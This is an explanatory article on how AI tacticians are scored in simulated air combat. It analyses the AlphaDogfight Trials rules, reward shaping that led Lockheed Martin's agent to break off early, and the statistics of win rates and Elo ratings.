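# Testing AI tacticians in simulated combat: how they are scored, and how their behaviour can mislead

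## What an AI tactician is and what a simulated fight can test

An AI tactician is a computer program that makes combat decisions, such as where to move, when to fire and when to break off. Some of these programs fly simulated fighter aircraft and others command simulated fleets. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes several uses for the ones that fly. They can give pilots in training believable opponents, let planners try out a mission before anyone flies it, and control unmanned combat aircraft. People who develop tactics also hope the programs will discover new manoeuvres. Developers usually test such programs by counting their wins in simulated fights. In the best-known test, the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It is easier to measure a score like that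 than to establish how far it carries over to real combat.

The Prussian general Clausewitz, in *On War*, gave tactics its standard meaning, the use of military forces in combat. He defined strategy as the use of combats for the object of the war. In his example of troops on the march, the choice of which side of a river to follow is strategic, because it settles where a battle may happen. The choice to march along a ridge instead of the valley road is tactical, because it affects how the troops would fight if a battle came. In the air, sending fighters over a particular coast is a strategic decision, and what a pilot does once a hostile aircraft appears is a tactical one. An AI tactician takes over at that point, after someone else has chosen the place, the sides and the reason for fighting.

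Designers also differ over how much of the flying the program does. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), the program sets the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle at every time step and picks one of four options (do nothing, fire a missile, fire the gun, use a defensive countermeasure). It therefore has to learn to fly as well as to fight. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, let the program choose only a heading, an altitude, a speed and the moment of weapon release, and leave the control surfaces to a conventional autopilot. Neither design has a separate command for breaking off, so the program does it by steering away.

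### Learning to fight by trial and error

The agent is the program that chooses the actions, and its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A programmer can write a policy by hand. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes one that slows the aircraft sharply when an opponent closes in from behind, so that the opponent overshoots. The paper comes from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator for the trials for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Writing policies by hand is slow, and Gorton and colleagues add that knowledge tends to be lost when an expert explains a tactic to the programmer who codes it.

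Reinforcement learning replaces hand-written rules with trial and error. Suppose a simulated fight lasts at most 100 steps. At each step the agent observes where the opponent is and then turns left, turns right, flies straight or fires. Its reward is 1 point if it destroys the opponent, −1 if the opponent destroys it, and 0 otherwise. At first the agent acts more or less at random and does badly. Occasionally it fires from behind the opponent and earns the point, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that firing from behind becomes slightly more likely. After enough fights, the agent routinely moves behind the opponent, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

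The usual formal version of this is the Markov decision process, which Gorton and colleagues set out in five parts: the possible states of the fight, the possible actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is typically a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a win at step 20 of the toy fight is worth about 0.82 and a win at step 100 about 0.37. The arithmetic alone therefore pushes the agent towards quick kills, and towards dragging out fights that it is going to lose. The transition function matters even more for an evaluator, because in a simulated fight the transition function is the simulator. An agent that trains only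 there has no other source of information about how aircraft turn or what bullets do.

A single point at the end of a long fight gives an agent little information to learn from. Designers commonly use reward shaping, which adds smaller, more frequent rewards for behaviour that seems helpful. DeMay and colleagues warn that this tends to encourage behaviour the designer never intended, and the toy fight shows how. Suppose the agent also earns 0.02 points for every step in which it keeps its nose on the opponent. Ignoring the discount, an agent that tracks the opponent from the start and destroys it at step 20 collects 1.4 points, while one that trails the opponent for all 100 steps and never fires collects 2. DeMay and colleagues preferred curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with an easier version of the task and moves towards the real one in stages.

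The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against present and past copies of itself, and it can become very strong this way without fighting a human pilot. The laboratory's system kept earlier versions of the agent and matched the newest version against them, using the stronger ones more often. Once the newest version won often enough, the system added it to the stored versions.

### Wargames, simulators and live flight

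"Wargame" has a narrower meaning among professionals than its everyday use for any mock battle. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines it as a model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* also requires the players to be human. If an automated system makes the decisions, NATO classes the exercise as computer- or simulation-assisted analysis, so a simulated fight between two AI agents is not a wargame under this definition.

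The label matters in practice because evaluators want a win rate they can reproduce, and a wargame is the wrong way to measure one. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that wargames are not reproducible, since people choose differently even when they face the same situation twice. It also describes wargames as qualitative, and says they can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

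Militaries classify simulations by whether the people and equipment are real. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, such as a cockpit trainer. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the equipment are simulated, and real people can give instructions but don't determine the outcome. In an example from the US Department of Defense's modelling glossary, a user orders a unit to move and engage a target, and the program calculates the unit's speed, the engagement's effect on the enemy and any resulting damage.

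AI agents do most of their fighting in constructive simulations. Because no human has to keep up, the computer can run a fight much faster than real time, and the evaluator can repeat it from the same starting positions as often as needed. The match against the F-16 pilot combined virtual and constructive simulation. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, while his opponent was software flying a simulated aircraft. DeMay and colleagues designed the headset display to give him information matching what the agent received.

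Live practice also falls short of combat, because nobody is trying to kill anybody. The US Navy air training command's dogfighting textbook for student pilots, CNATRA's *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering, T-45 Strike* (2016), has sections on training rules, the "knock-it-off" call that stops a fight, and the requirements for a valid shot. Whether a student pilot wins, like whether an agent wins, depends on how someone has defined a hit. An agent flying a real aircraft, as agents have done in tests since 2022, fits none of the three categories, because a simulated pilot is operating real equipment.

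### The terms of a dogfight

A dogfight is combat between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other, which specialists call combat within visual range. A fighter's gun normally points straight ahead, so the pilot has to aim the whole aircraft. Much therefore depends on nose position, meaning where each aircraft's nose points relative to the other aircraft. A pilot behind an opponent with the nose on target can shoot while the opponent cannot shoot back, but when two aircraft meet nose to nose, both can shoot. Simulators represent this geometry with a weapons engagement zone, the region in front of an aircraft in which the simulator counts its weapon as doing damage.

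Closing speed is the rate at which the distance between two aircraft shrinks. Two fighters flying straight at each other at 250 metres per second have a closing speed of 500 metres per second, and cover the last kilometre between them in two seconds. A fighter chasing from behind at 260 metres per second, against a target doing 250, needs 100 seconds to close the same distance. A head-on shot therefore allows hardly any time to aim and brings both aircraft close to a collision. Pilots call the moment when the two aircraft pass each other the merge.

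The hard deck is the minimum altitude, and an aircraft that goes below it loses. In live training it is set well above the ground, so that a pilot who misjudges a dive loses the exercise instead of crashing.

Combat beyond visual range begins at roughly 40 kilometres and depends on radar and missiles. Sun and Tan say it is hard to learn because the agent sees only part of the situation, has few weapons, makes decisions that take a long time to play out, and has to manage its energy, the speed and height that an aircraft uses up in manoeuvring. Long-range missiles have made dogfights rare since the end of the Cold War, but DARPA chose the dogfight as a challenge problem to build pilots' trust in automation and as a way into more complicated teamwork between people and machines. Gorton and colleagues recommend more research on the longer ranges.

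### Why developers simulate at all

Learning by trial and error takes many trials. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) reports a training run of 2,500 fights, each between two pairs of aircraft and lasting up to 15 minutes. If every fight lasted the full 15 minutes, the run would take 625 hours, or 26 days of continuous fighting. With four missiles per aircraft in each fight, up to 40,000 missiles could be fired across the run. No air force would pay to do this with real aircraft just to train one team in one scenario.

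Training in real aircraft would be dangerous as well as expensive, because a reinforcement learner improves by making mistakes, and its early mistakes include flying into the ground. In a simulator, a crash uses only a fraction of a second of computing time. Developers can also combine real and simulated elements, and Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* describes adjusting the proportion for cost, safety and security. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which followed the AlphaDogfight Trials, planned to move its agents in stages from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft such as the F-16.

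### Three questions to keep apart

Simulation is a very good way to test whether an agent wins under a fixed set of rules. Simulated fights take few resources to run, so if 100 of them leave the answer in doubt, an evaluator can run 10,000. More fights give a more precise win rate, but only for the opponents and starting positions in the test.

Winning more simulated fights doesn't show that the rules resemble combat, because every win comes from the same simulator. In the 2026 experiment with pairs of aircraft, the battlefield was a rectangle 200 kilometres by 100, and an aircraft that touched the edge counted as destroyed. An agent that learned to drive opponents into the edge would win many fights with a skill that is useless in real airspace, which has no such boundary. The AlphaDogfight agents had what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information", meaning they always knew exactly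 where the opponent was and what it was doing, which no pilot does. To find out how much such a feature matters, an evaluator has to change the simulator or test the agent outside it.

An agent could beat every opponent in a perfectly faithful simulator and still fight in a way that no commander would allow. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, a team wins if it destroys both enemy aircraft, even if it loses one of its own. An agent trained only on that result is not rewarded for avoiding the loss. Gorton and colleagues mention other things a human pilot considers, including the use of resources, the risk of revealing one's position by switching on a sensor, and safety in general. They describe a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a separate reward for each aim, though somebody still has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

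That decision depends on what the agent is for. An opponent in a pilot's training simulator should fight as a human enemy would, because one that wins by methods no human would use may teach the pilot the wrong habits. An unmanned aircraft doesn't have to fight like a person, and its owner might accept losing it in exchange for an enemy fighter, a trade that is much harder to accept with a pilot aboard.

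## Writing the rules of the simulated fight

The designer of a simulated fight must decide what counts as a hit, how much damage it does, when the fight ends and what happens to an aircraft that flies too low. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that scores best under those rules, including any chosen for convenience. The rules of the AlphaDogfight Trials are simple enough that we can work out on paper which tactic they favour, and the two finalists followed that tactic to different degrees.

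### The AlphaDogfight rules

Lockheed Martin's team, whose agent finished second, published the rules along with its own design in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023). Two simulated F-16s fought without missiles or teammates. JSBSim, an open-source flight simulation program, calculated how each aircraft responded to its controls. An agent could adjust its aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, so each agent could make up to 15,000 decisions.

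Each aircraft had a health score, and an agent won when its opponent's health reached zero. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below the hard deck, at 1,000 ft. If both aircraft were still flying after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

Neither aircraft fired anything. The weapons engagement zone was a cone projecting from the nose, 2 degrees wide and running from 500 to 3,000 ft (about 150 to 910 metres), and an opponent inside it lost health automatically. (Some accounts call it a 1-degree cone, because they measure from the centre line to the edge.) The cone is about 105 ft across at its far end but only about 17 ft across at 500 ft, roughly half the wingspan of an F-16. The damage per second was

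(3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance between the aircraft in feet. That gives no damage at 3,000 ft, half a unit per second at 1,750 ft and a full unit per second at 500 ft. Any closer than 500 ft, the damage dropped straight back to zero.

The starting positions are part of the rules too. The five fights against the human pilot, call sign Banger, started at different altitudes but always at the merge, with the two aircraft on opposite headings and little sideways separation, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020). Both sides therefore had a head-on shot almost at once in every fight, without having to manoeuvre for it.

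A pilot can also use a safety limit against an opponent. Ben Bell, who led development of the winning agent at the small company Heron Systems, says in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that Heron's earlier agents flew through the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. Banger took the fifth fight down towards the hard deck, apparently to see whether the agent would do it again, but it stayed above the deck and won.

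### Working through a head-on pass

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of v feet per second, and one of them keeps its nose exactly on the other. The target enters the cone's range at 3,000 ft and leaves it at 500 ft, so it spends 2500/v seconds taking damage. Over that time the damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 unit per second, which averages out at one half. The total is therefore

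½ × 2500/v = 1250/v

Two aircraft flying at a little over 500 mph each have a closing speed of about 1,500 ft per second. At that speed the attack lasts 1.67 seconds and does 0.83 units of damage. An attacker that turns away earlier, at a distance of b feet, does

(3000 − b)² / 5000v

which comes to 0.65 units if b is 800. Turning away 300 ft early shortens the attack by only a fifth of a second, but it gives up 23% of the damage, because the damage rate is highest at the end.

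How close 0.83 comes to a kill depends on how much health an aircraft starts with, and Pope and colleagues don't give that figure. One unit is a reasonable assumption, because a different dogfight simulator, described in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), starts each aircraft at one. It would also fit the account in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, in which Heron's agent wore Banger down over a series of looping merges. It doesn't fit easily with Pope and colleagues' remark that their training fights sometimes ended one step after the first hit, since by the formula one step can remove at most 0.02 units. The 23% loss from turning away early holds whatever the starting health was.

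If it was one unit, a perfect pass down to 500 ft destroys an undamaged opponent at any closing speed up to 1,250 ft per second, or about 425 mph for each aircraft. A perfect pass that stops at 800 ft does so only up to 968 ft per second, so between those two speeds the attacker must continue the pass inside 800 ft to destroy the opponent.

A different damage rule would have made those 300 ft worthless. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* uses constant damage, and an aircraft can survive one second of it. If that rule applied in the AlphaDogfight cone, at a closing speed of 1,500 ft per second, an accurate attacker would get its kill while still 1,500 ft away and have no reason to come closer. The sloping rule is probably more realistic, since guns work better at short range, but it makes the most dangerous part of a head-on pass the most valuable.

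A position behind the opponent is still better. From 1,000 ft behind, an attacker does 0.8 units of damage per second and takes none. But it is hard to get there against an opponent that flies equally well. Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, says in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that as the company's agents improved at ordinary manoeuvring, they struggled to get a steady shot at one another, and many training fights ended in draws. Some agents began opening with a head-on shot instead. They won more often, so Heron kept them. Darcey says that nobody programmed the attack and that the reward depended mainly on the distance to the target and the angle between it and the aircraft's nose.

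### Why Lockheed Martin's agent lost the exchange

Heron's agent, Falco, met Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, in the final. The two flew at each other head-on, and in most fights PHANG-MAN did not survive the first exchange. Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN scored 7% more hits than Falco, but from farther away, so its average hit did less damage. Inside about 800 ft, PHANG-MAN seemed to stop attacking and manoeuvre for a better position in the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking. Falco tended to finish these fights with little health left.

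The formula gives a similar result. If both agents start with one unit of health and aim perfectly at a closing speed of 1,250 ft per second, Falco does 1.00 units of damage and takes 0.77, so it wins with about 0.23 of its health left. At 1,500 ft per second, both aircraft survive the first pass, Falco with 0.35 and PHANG-MAN with 0.17. If they turn round and make a second pass, PHANG-MAN runs out of health early in it and Falco survives with about 0.19.

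Bell explained these fights differently, telling Aviation Week that Heron's agent flew more smoothly and kept its nose steadier because it adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, where many competitors seemed to make 50 adjustments. Both aircraft were doing damage, but Falco gained whenever Lockheed's nose drifted out of line for a fraction of a second. Steadier aim must have helped. By the formula, though, an agent that keeps going to 500 ft needs to be on target only 77% of the time to match one with perfect aim that turns away at 800 ft. PHANG-MAN's higher number of hits is also hard to reconcile with worse aim, unless the extra hits came later in the fights where it survived the opening. The distance at which PHANG-MAN broke off looks like the bigger cause.

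PHANG-MAN's caution had some value. When it got through the first exchange, it could generally reach a better position and hold it. But the rules made the first exchange so damaging that PHANG-MAN seldom had the chance.

### What the rules left out

The agents had perfect information about the opponent's position, speed, attitude, rate of rotation and health, with no sensor noise. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that perceiving what the opponent is doing is the hardest part of a dogfight for a human pilot, because small changes in the other aircraft's turn reveal its next move. Banger's headset did give him some help, including an icon that pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view.

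The simulator had no trigger, ammunition or bullets, and pointing the nose accurately was enough to guarantee damage. According to Bell, this meant the agents didn't have to learn when to fire, a decision that comes up too rarely in training to provide much data. A pilot with a real gun has to judge the range, the target's plane of motion and how far ahead of it to aim, all at once. A US Navy squadron commander estimates in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that a head-on merge leaves about three seconds for this, and calls the result a low-probability shot.

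Collisions seem to have had no consequences in the simulation. Pope and colleagues list only two ways for a fight to end, the clock running out and an aircraft reaching zero health. Neither their damage formula nor their hard-deck rule covers collisions. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Falco sometimes veered away within 100 ft of a collision. Collisions are a real risk for human pilots. A flight-test officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF First AI Against Human Dogfights* cites dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades.

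The winning tactic leaves little time to avoid a collision. If two aircraft on a collision course are closing at 1,500 ft per second, an attacker that holds its aim until they are 500 ft apart has a third of a second left before impact. Even an immediate 9 g turn, about the hardest an F-16 can make, would move it only 16 ft off its path. Starting the same turn at 800 ft would move it about 41 ft. PHANG-MAN's habit of breaking off at that distance would have mattered a good deal in real aircraft, but the scoring gave no credit for it.

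US training rules keep pilots out of this situation by forbidding them to pass within 500 ft of another aircraft or to fire guns from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out head-on attacks. The simulator enforced neither limit, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said that both aircraft routinely broke them. Leaving the limits out wasn't obviously a mistake, because they wouldn't apply in a war. But it did affect the match with the human, since Banger had spent his career building habits around them and the agent had not. An evaluator interested in combat can reasonably leave out the 500 ft rule, but the simulation still needs to model the collisions that the rule exists to prevent.

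Debris is another reason to keep a distance. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly through the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. The simulator ended the fight at the moment of the kill, so the score ignored anything that would have happened to the winner even a third of a second later.

The simulation left out the forces a pilot feels in a hard turn, which helped the human, Banger, who sat in a chair. In the fifth fight, in which he lasted longest, he made several 9 g turns that would have taken a heavy toll on him in a real cockpit. An agent flying a real F-16 would not tire in the same way.

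The rules also scored a winner with 2% of its health left the same as an undamaged one. Bell told Sandboxx News that Falco gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk, and that it would take a neutral merge if it calculated a 51% chance of a kill. That threshold makes sense if a loss is exactly as bad as a kill is good. Suppose instead that losing the aircraft matters L times as much as destroying the enemy's, that staying out of the fight has zero value, and that every attack destroys one of the two aircraft. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% if L is 3 and 90% if L is 9. Bell said Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety.

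### Reward shaping in PHANG-MAN

The simulator rewarded an agent for the damage it did to its opponent. An untrained agent earns almost no reward this way, because it will rarely point its nose within 1 degree of another aircraft by accident. Lockheed Martin's team therefore relied heavily on reward shaping. Former military pilots watched recordings of the agent's fights, and the team revised the rewards in response.

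PHANG-MAN consists of four policies. Three can fly the aircraft, each with its own fighting style, and the fourth, a selector, picks which one is in control ten times a second. The team first trained the three flying policies for up to a month each, then froze them and trained the selector.

The control-zone policy tries to get behind the opponent and stay there. Pilots use "control zone" for the area behind an aircraft's tail where nothing the opponent does can shake off the attacker. Most of this policy's character comes from a reward for relative position, which Pope and colleagues write as

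(θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1

Here θ is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, and φ is the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 means 180 degrees. S(φ) works as a switch, close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when the agent is in front. An agent directly behind the opponent with its nose on target scores 1. An agent with the opponent on its tail scores −1, and so does an agent flying nose to nose with perfect aim, because the two θ terms cancel once S(φ) is 1. This policy therefore learned to treat a head-on pass as no better than being chased.

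Other terms reward the agent for closing in from behind and for scoring hits, and penalise it for taking hits, getting too close behind the opponent and flying too low. The altitude penalty reaches half its full strength at 1,300 ft, which keeps the agent well above the hard deck at 1,000 ft.

The two shooter policies replace the position term with a penalty that depends only on how far the nose points away from the target, so they learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. The penalty is this angle, θ, raised to the power 4/9, and the exponent makes the last few degrees count for more. Improving the aim from 10 degrees to 1 reduces the penalty by about 0.18, compared with 0.05 if the penalty were proportional to the angle. The aggressive shooter gets a larger reward for hits at closer range. The conservative shooter gets the same reward across most of the cone's range, so it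 will hold a position from which it does a little damage at a time.

The selector's reward depends mostly on hits made and taken, with smaller terms for aim and altitude. Lockheed's team trained another version on hits alone. In 300 fights against three of the team's own agents, that version won 91 more than it lost. Two versions that used the same three flying policies but kept the terms for aim and altitude won 119 and 126 more than they lost. Those terms probably helped, though the starting positions in training also differed between these versions.

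### How training taught PHANG-MAN to back off

The shooter policies trained in fights that began with one aircraft already in the other's cone. These fights tended to end soon after the first hit, so the policies had few examples of shooting and being shot at to learn from. To provide more, Lockheed's team multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten.

That changed which tactics made sense. A perfect head-on pass at 1,500 ft per second removes 83% of one unit of health, but only about 8% of ten units. An agent trained with ten units typically has many more exchanges in a fight, so it benefits from giving up some damage now for a better position later. In the competition there was often no later exchange. Pope and colleagues suspect that the longer training fights led PHANG-MAN to put positioning ahead of immediate damage.

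The team attributes PHANG-MAN's habit of giving away fights it had nearly won to a separate cause. The simulator reported the opponent's health, but the team didn't pass this on to any of the four policies, and no reward depended on it. PHANG-MAN therefore flew the same way against an opponent with 2% of its health left, when one more second of shooting would have finished the fight, as it would have against an undamaged one.

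The published reward terms suggest another cause, which Pope and colleagues don't discuss. PHANG-MAN's reward for hitting the opponent falls to half strength at 1,000 ft, about 12% at 900 ft and about 2% at 800 ft, although the simulator's damage rate keeps rising as the aircraft get closer. The penalty for taking a hit stays almost at full strength down to 500 ft. All four policies had some version of these two terms. In a head-on pass at 800 ft, the selector's reward for a hit was about 0.09 and its penalty for taking one was about 5. An agent trained on those numbers ought to turn away at around that distance, even with normal health.

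The two explanations could both be true. Training one version that keeps normal health and another with the reward for hits extended down to 500 ft would show how much each contributes, but Pope and colleagues report neither experiment. The reward terms seem the likelier main cause, because PHANG-MAN broke off at about the distance where the reward disappears.

### Predicting behaviour from an omission

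An evaluator can do much of this reasoning before any training starts. The first job is to list everything that makes a real pilot hold back, and to write next to each item what the simulator deducts for it. Where the deduction is zero, the evaluator asks what behaviour the missing cost normally prevents. For the AlphaDogfight rules the list might begin like this:

| Missing from the rules | What a real pilot avoids because of it | What to expect from an agent or pilot in the simulator |
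|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Flying at an opponent who may not turn away | Head-on attacks held until 500 ft |
| Anything after the kill | Shooting with no way out | No escape planned once the opponent is nearly dead |
| Trigger and ammunition | Wasting rounds on poor shots | Nose on target at every chance inside 3,000 ft |
| Sensor noise and blind spots | Losing sight of the opponent | Turns that hide the opponent behind the aircraft's own wings or body |
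| g-forces on the human | Long, hard turns | A human who keeps turning at 9 g |
| Any cost for surviving damage | Trading hits | Even exchanges whenever the agent aims slightly better |

A missing penalty matters only if the AI gains something from the behaviour, so the next step is to estimate that gain, as with the head-on pass. Some entries turn out to be minor. With unlimited ammunition, an AI loses nothing by firing from 2,900 ft, but firing from that range does only 0.04 units of damage per second, so it will rarely decide a fight. The lack of a collision rule matters far more, because almost a quarter of the damage in a perfect head-on pass comes in the last 300 ft.

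The evaluator should repeat the estimate with the reward used in training, because the agent learns from that reward and not from the official score. From the competition rules alone, a reader would have expected PHANG-MAN to press on to 500 ft, but its reward terms suggest that it would break off at around 900 ft.

A programmer can also test a prediction fairly easily by writing a simple agent that always does the suspect thing and running it against the existing opponents. If it wins more than its flying skill would explain, a learning agent will probably find the same trick. Simplified simulators are useful for this because they run quickly. In a thesis on autonomous air combat, Greco (2026) tries out reward shaping in toy models before moving to JSBSim, with realistic aircraft dynamics and safety constraints.

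The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of each item on the list. Javorsek, quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), said the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact that we weren't thinking about". Changing the rules also means starting a new list. DARPA's next round of simulated fights added a missile, teammates and restrictions on firing when a friendly aircraft might be hit, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*. An evaluator would want to know how many points such a simulator deducts when an agent fires across a teammate's path and misses, because without a penalty the agent has no reason to stop taking that shot.

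## Choosing opponents and counting wins

An agent's win rate depends on whom it fights, even when the rules are fixed. A policy that simply turns towards its opponent will almost always destroy a target flying in a straight line, but that result is weak evidence of how it would do against a pilot who turns to fight. The organisers of the AlphaDogfight Trials made the opponents harder in stages, starting with a target that never reacted and ending with an experienced F-16 pilot.

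### The ladder and the tournament

The Johns Hopkins laboratory built the test opponents, and DeMay and colleagues describe them in order of difficulty. Zombie flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. Rosie made small changes of altitude and speed at set times, whatever the other aircraft did. BUD FSM, which the laboratory likened to a novice pilot, recognised the state of the fight and picked a scripted response. AlphaMav0 learned by self-play and represented an expert pilot.

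The easy opponents helped the teams find basic faults. At the first trial, in November 2019, the competitors' agents struggled just to fly the aircraft, so beating even an easy opponent like Zombie showed progress. Lockheed Martin's team kept a separate score for each opponent during training. If one opponent kept driving the agent into the hard deck, the team knew that the agent needed better low-altitude tactics. An average over all opponents would have hidden that weakness.

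Eight teams reached the finals in August 2020. On the first day they fought five of the laboratory's agents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. On the second day they played a round robin, with up to 20 fights per pairing and starting positions that ranged from a clear advantage to a clear disadvantage. On the third day the four teams with the highest cumulative scores played a knockout, with 20 fights per match, all from neutral positions. Heron Systems beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2, Lockheed Martin beat a small company called PhysicsAI 13–2, and Heron beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final.

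The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron had 213 kills and 16 deaths against other agents, winning 93% of the fights that produced a winner. If those totals include the knockout matches, Heron lost 6 of its 39 decisive knockout fights (15%) and 10 of the other 190 (5%). The weaker opponents of the first two days therefore raised its overall win rate considerably, and the different starting positions may have raised it too.

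Both finalists had trained against many opponents. Heron's Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents, which differed in their rewards, how they controlled the aircraft and the design of their neural networks. Bell told Aviation Week that this variety allowed Falco to beat every opponent it met. Lockheed's PHANG-MAN trained against itself and 30 other opponents, some of which imitated other teams' agents. It faced the ones it had difficulty beating more often.

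### The match against Banger

Heron's agent then beat Banger 5–0 in about ten minutes. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also won a five-fight match 5–0, against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Press coverage mostly left out Lockheed's result, but it limits what we can infer from Heron's score. The final had just shown a large gap between the two agents, yet their scores against a human were identical. When both agents win every fight, the scores can't show which agent is better or how much better either is than the pilot.

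The human pilot had one formal advantage, because he could change his tactics whenever he liked, while DARPA did not allow the agents to learn during the event. Banger had watched the earlier fights and came with evasive manoeuvres in mind. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he began by following the basic training rules, then tried to work out the agent's methods, and survived longer with each round, though he never hit Falco.

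Five fights gave the pilot little time to learn, so the test couldn't show how long a good pilot would take to learn to counter the agent. An agent in service might face the same enemy many times. If every aircraft in a squadron carries the same frozen policy, an enemy who survives a fight with one learns something about all the others.

In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Colonel Javorsek qualifies the result, saying that the AI consistently beat a human pilot "in this limited environment".

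### Turning wins into a rating

The laboratory used the Elo system to estimate how its own training agents compared. Arpad Elo invented it to rank chess players. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player will win. In the form most people now use, a player who is D points ahead should score

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two equal players each score 0.5. Turning the formula round gives the gap that corresponds to a given score:

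D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Heron scored 16 out of 20 in the final, so p is 0.8, p/(1 − p) is 4, and the gap is about 241 points. (Elo's original version, which DeMay and colleagues describe, treats each performance as a draw from a bell curve around the player's skill. It gives 238.)

The way draws are counted can change the rating gap considerably. Lockheed's 13–2 win over PhysicsAI leaves five of the 20 fights unaccounted for. If those five were draws, Lockheed scored 15.5 out of 20 and the gap is 215 points. If we ignore them, the gap is 325. In a dogfight, a draw might mean that both agents defended well or that neither could aim, so an evaluator should report draws separately before including them in a rating.

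A 5–0 score cannot be converted into an Elo gap, because p is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Any finite gap implies that the weaker side will sometimes win, and five fights are too few to estimate how often.

### What five wins out of five can prove

Suppose Falco had the same chance p of winning each fight against Banger, and that no fight affected another. It would win all five with probability p⁵. A 95% confidence interval normally leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the win rate at which five straight wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

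p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.478

The score is therefore consistent with a true win rate of about 48%, which would make the agent slightly worse than the pilot. An evaluator who cares only about the lower limit can put the whole 5% chance of error at that end, which raises the limit to 55%.

Statisticians call this kind of interval exact, or Clopper–Pearson. For the main AlphaDogfight results, counting only fights with a winner, it gives:

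| Match | Score | Win rate | 95% interval | Elo gap and its interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron v. all other agents | 213–16 | 93% | 89% to 96% | mixed opponents |
| Heron v. Aurora | 17–2 | 89% | 67% to 99% | 372 (122 to 752) |
| Lockheed v. PhysicsAI | 13–2 | 87% | 60% to 98% | 325 (67 to 709) |
| Heron v. Lockheed | 16–4 | 80% | 56% to 94% | 241 (44 to 486) |
| Heron v. Banger | 5–0 | 100% | 48% to 100% | no finite value (−15 upwards) |

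The final is good evidence that Heron's agent was better than Lockheed's under those rules and from those starting positions, but the score is consistent with anything from a slight edge to near-total dominance.

A true win rate of 48% against Banger is still hard to believe, because Falco took no damage from him in five fights. An agent only as good as the pilot would normally have taken some. Damage dealt and received in each fight is more informative than a count of wins, and in a small test an evaluator should record both.

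The calculation also assumed that the five fights were independent, but they weren't. Banger was learning, so Falco's chance of winning may have fallen from one round to the next, in which case there was no single win rate to estimate. Every fight began at the merge, with only the altitude changed. If Falco won all five because Banger couldn't counter a head-on gun attack, the match is closer to one observation than to five, and with one win out of one the lower limit on the win rate is 2.5%.

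If two agents' policies contain no randomness, simulated fights between them from the same starting position on the same machine should be identical, so a thousand repeats amount to one result. But Lockheed's team found that outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors, and that over thousands of control steps this sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its actions to two. The effect of such small differences also suggests that many of these fights were close.

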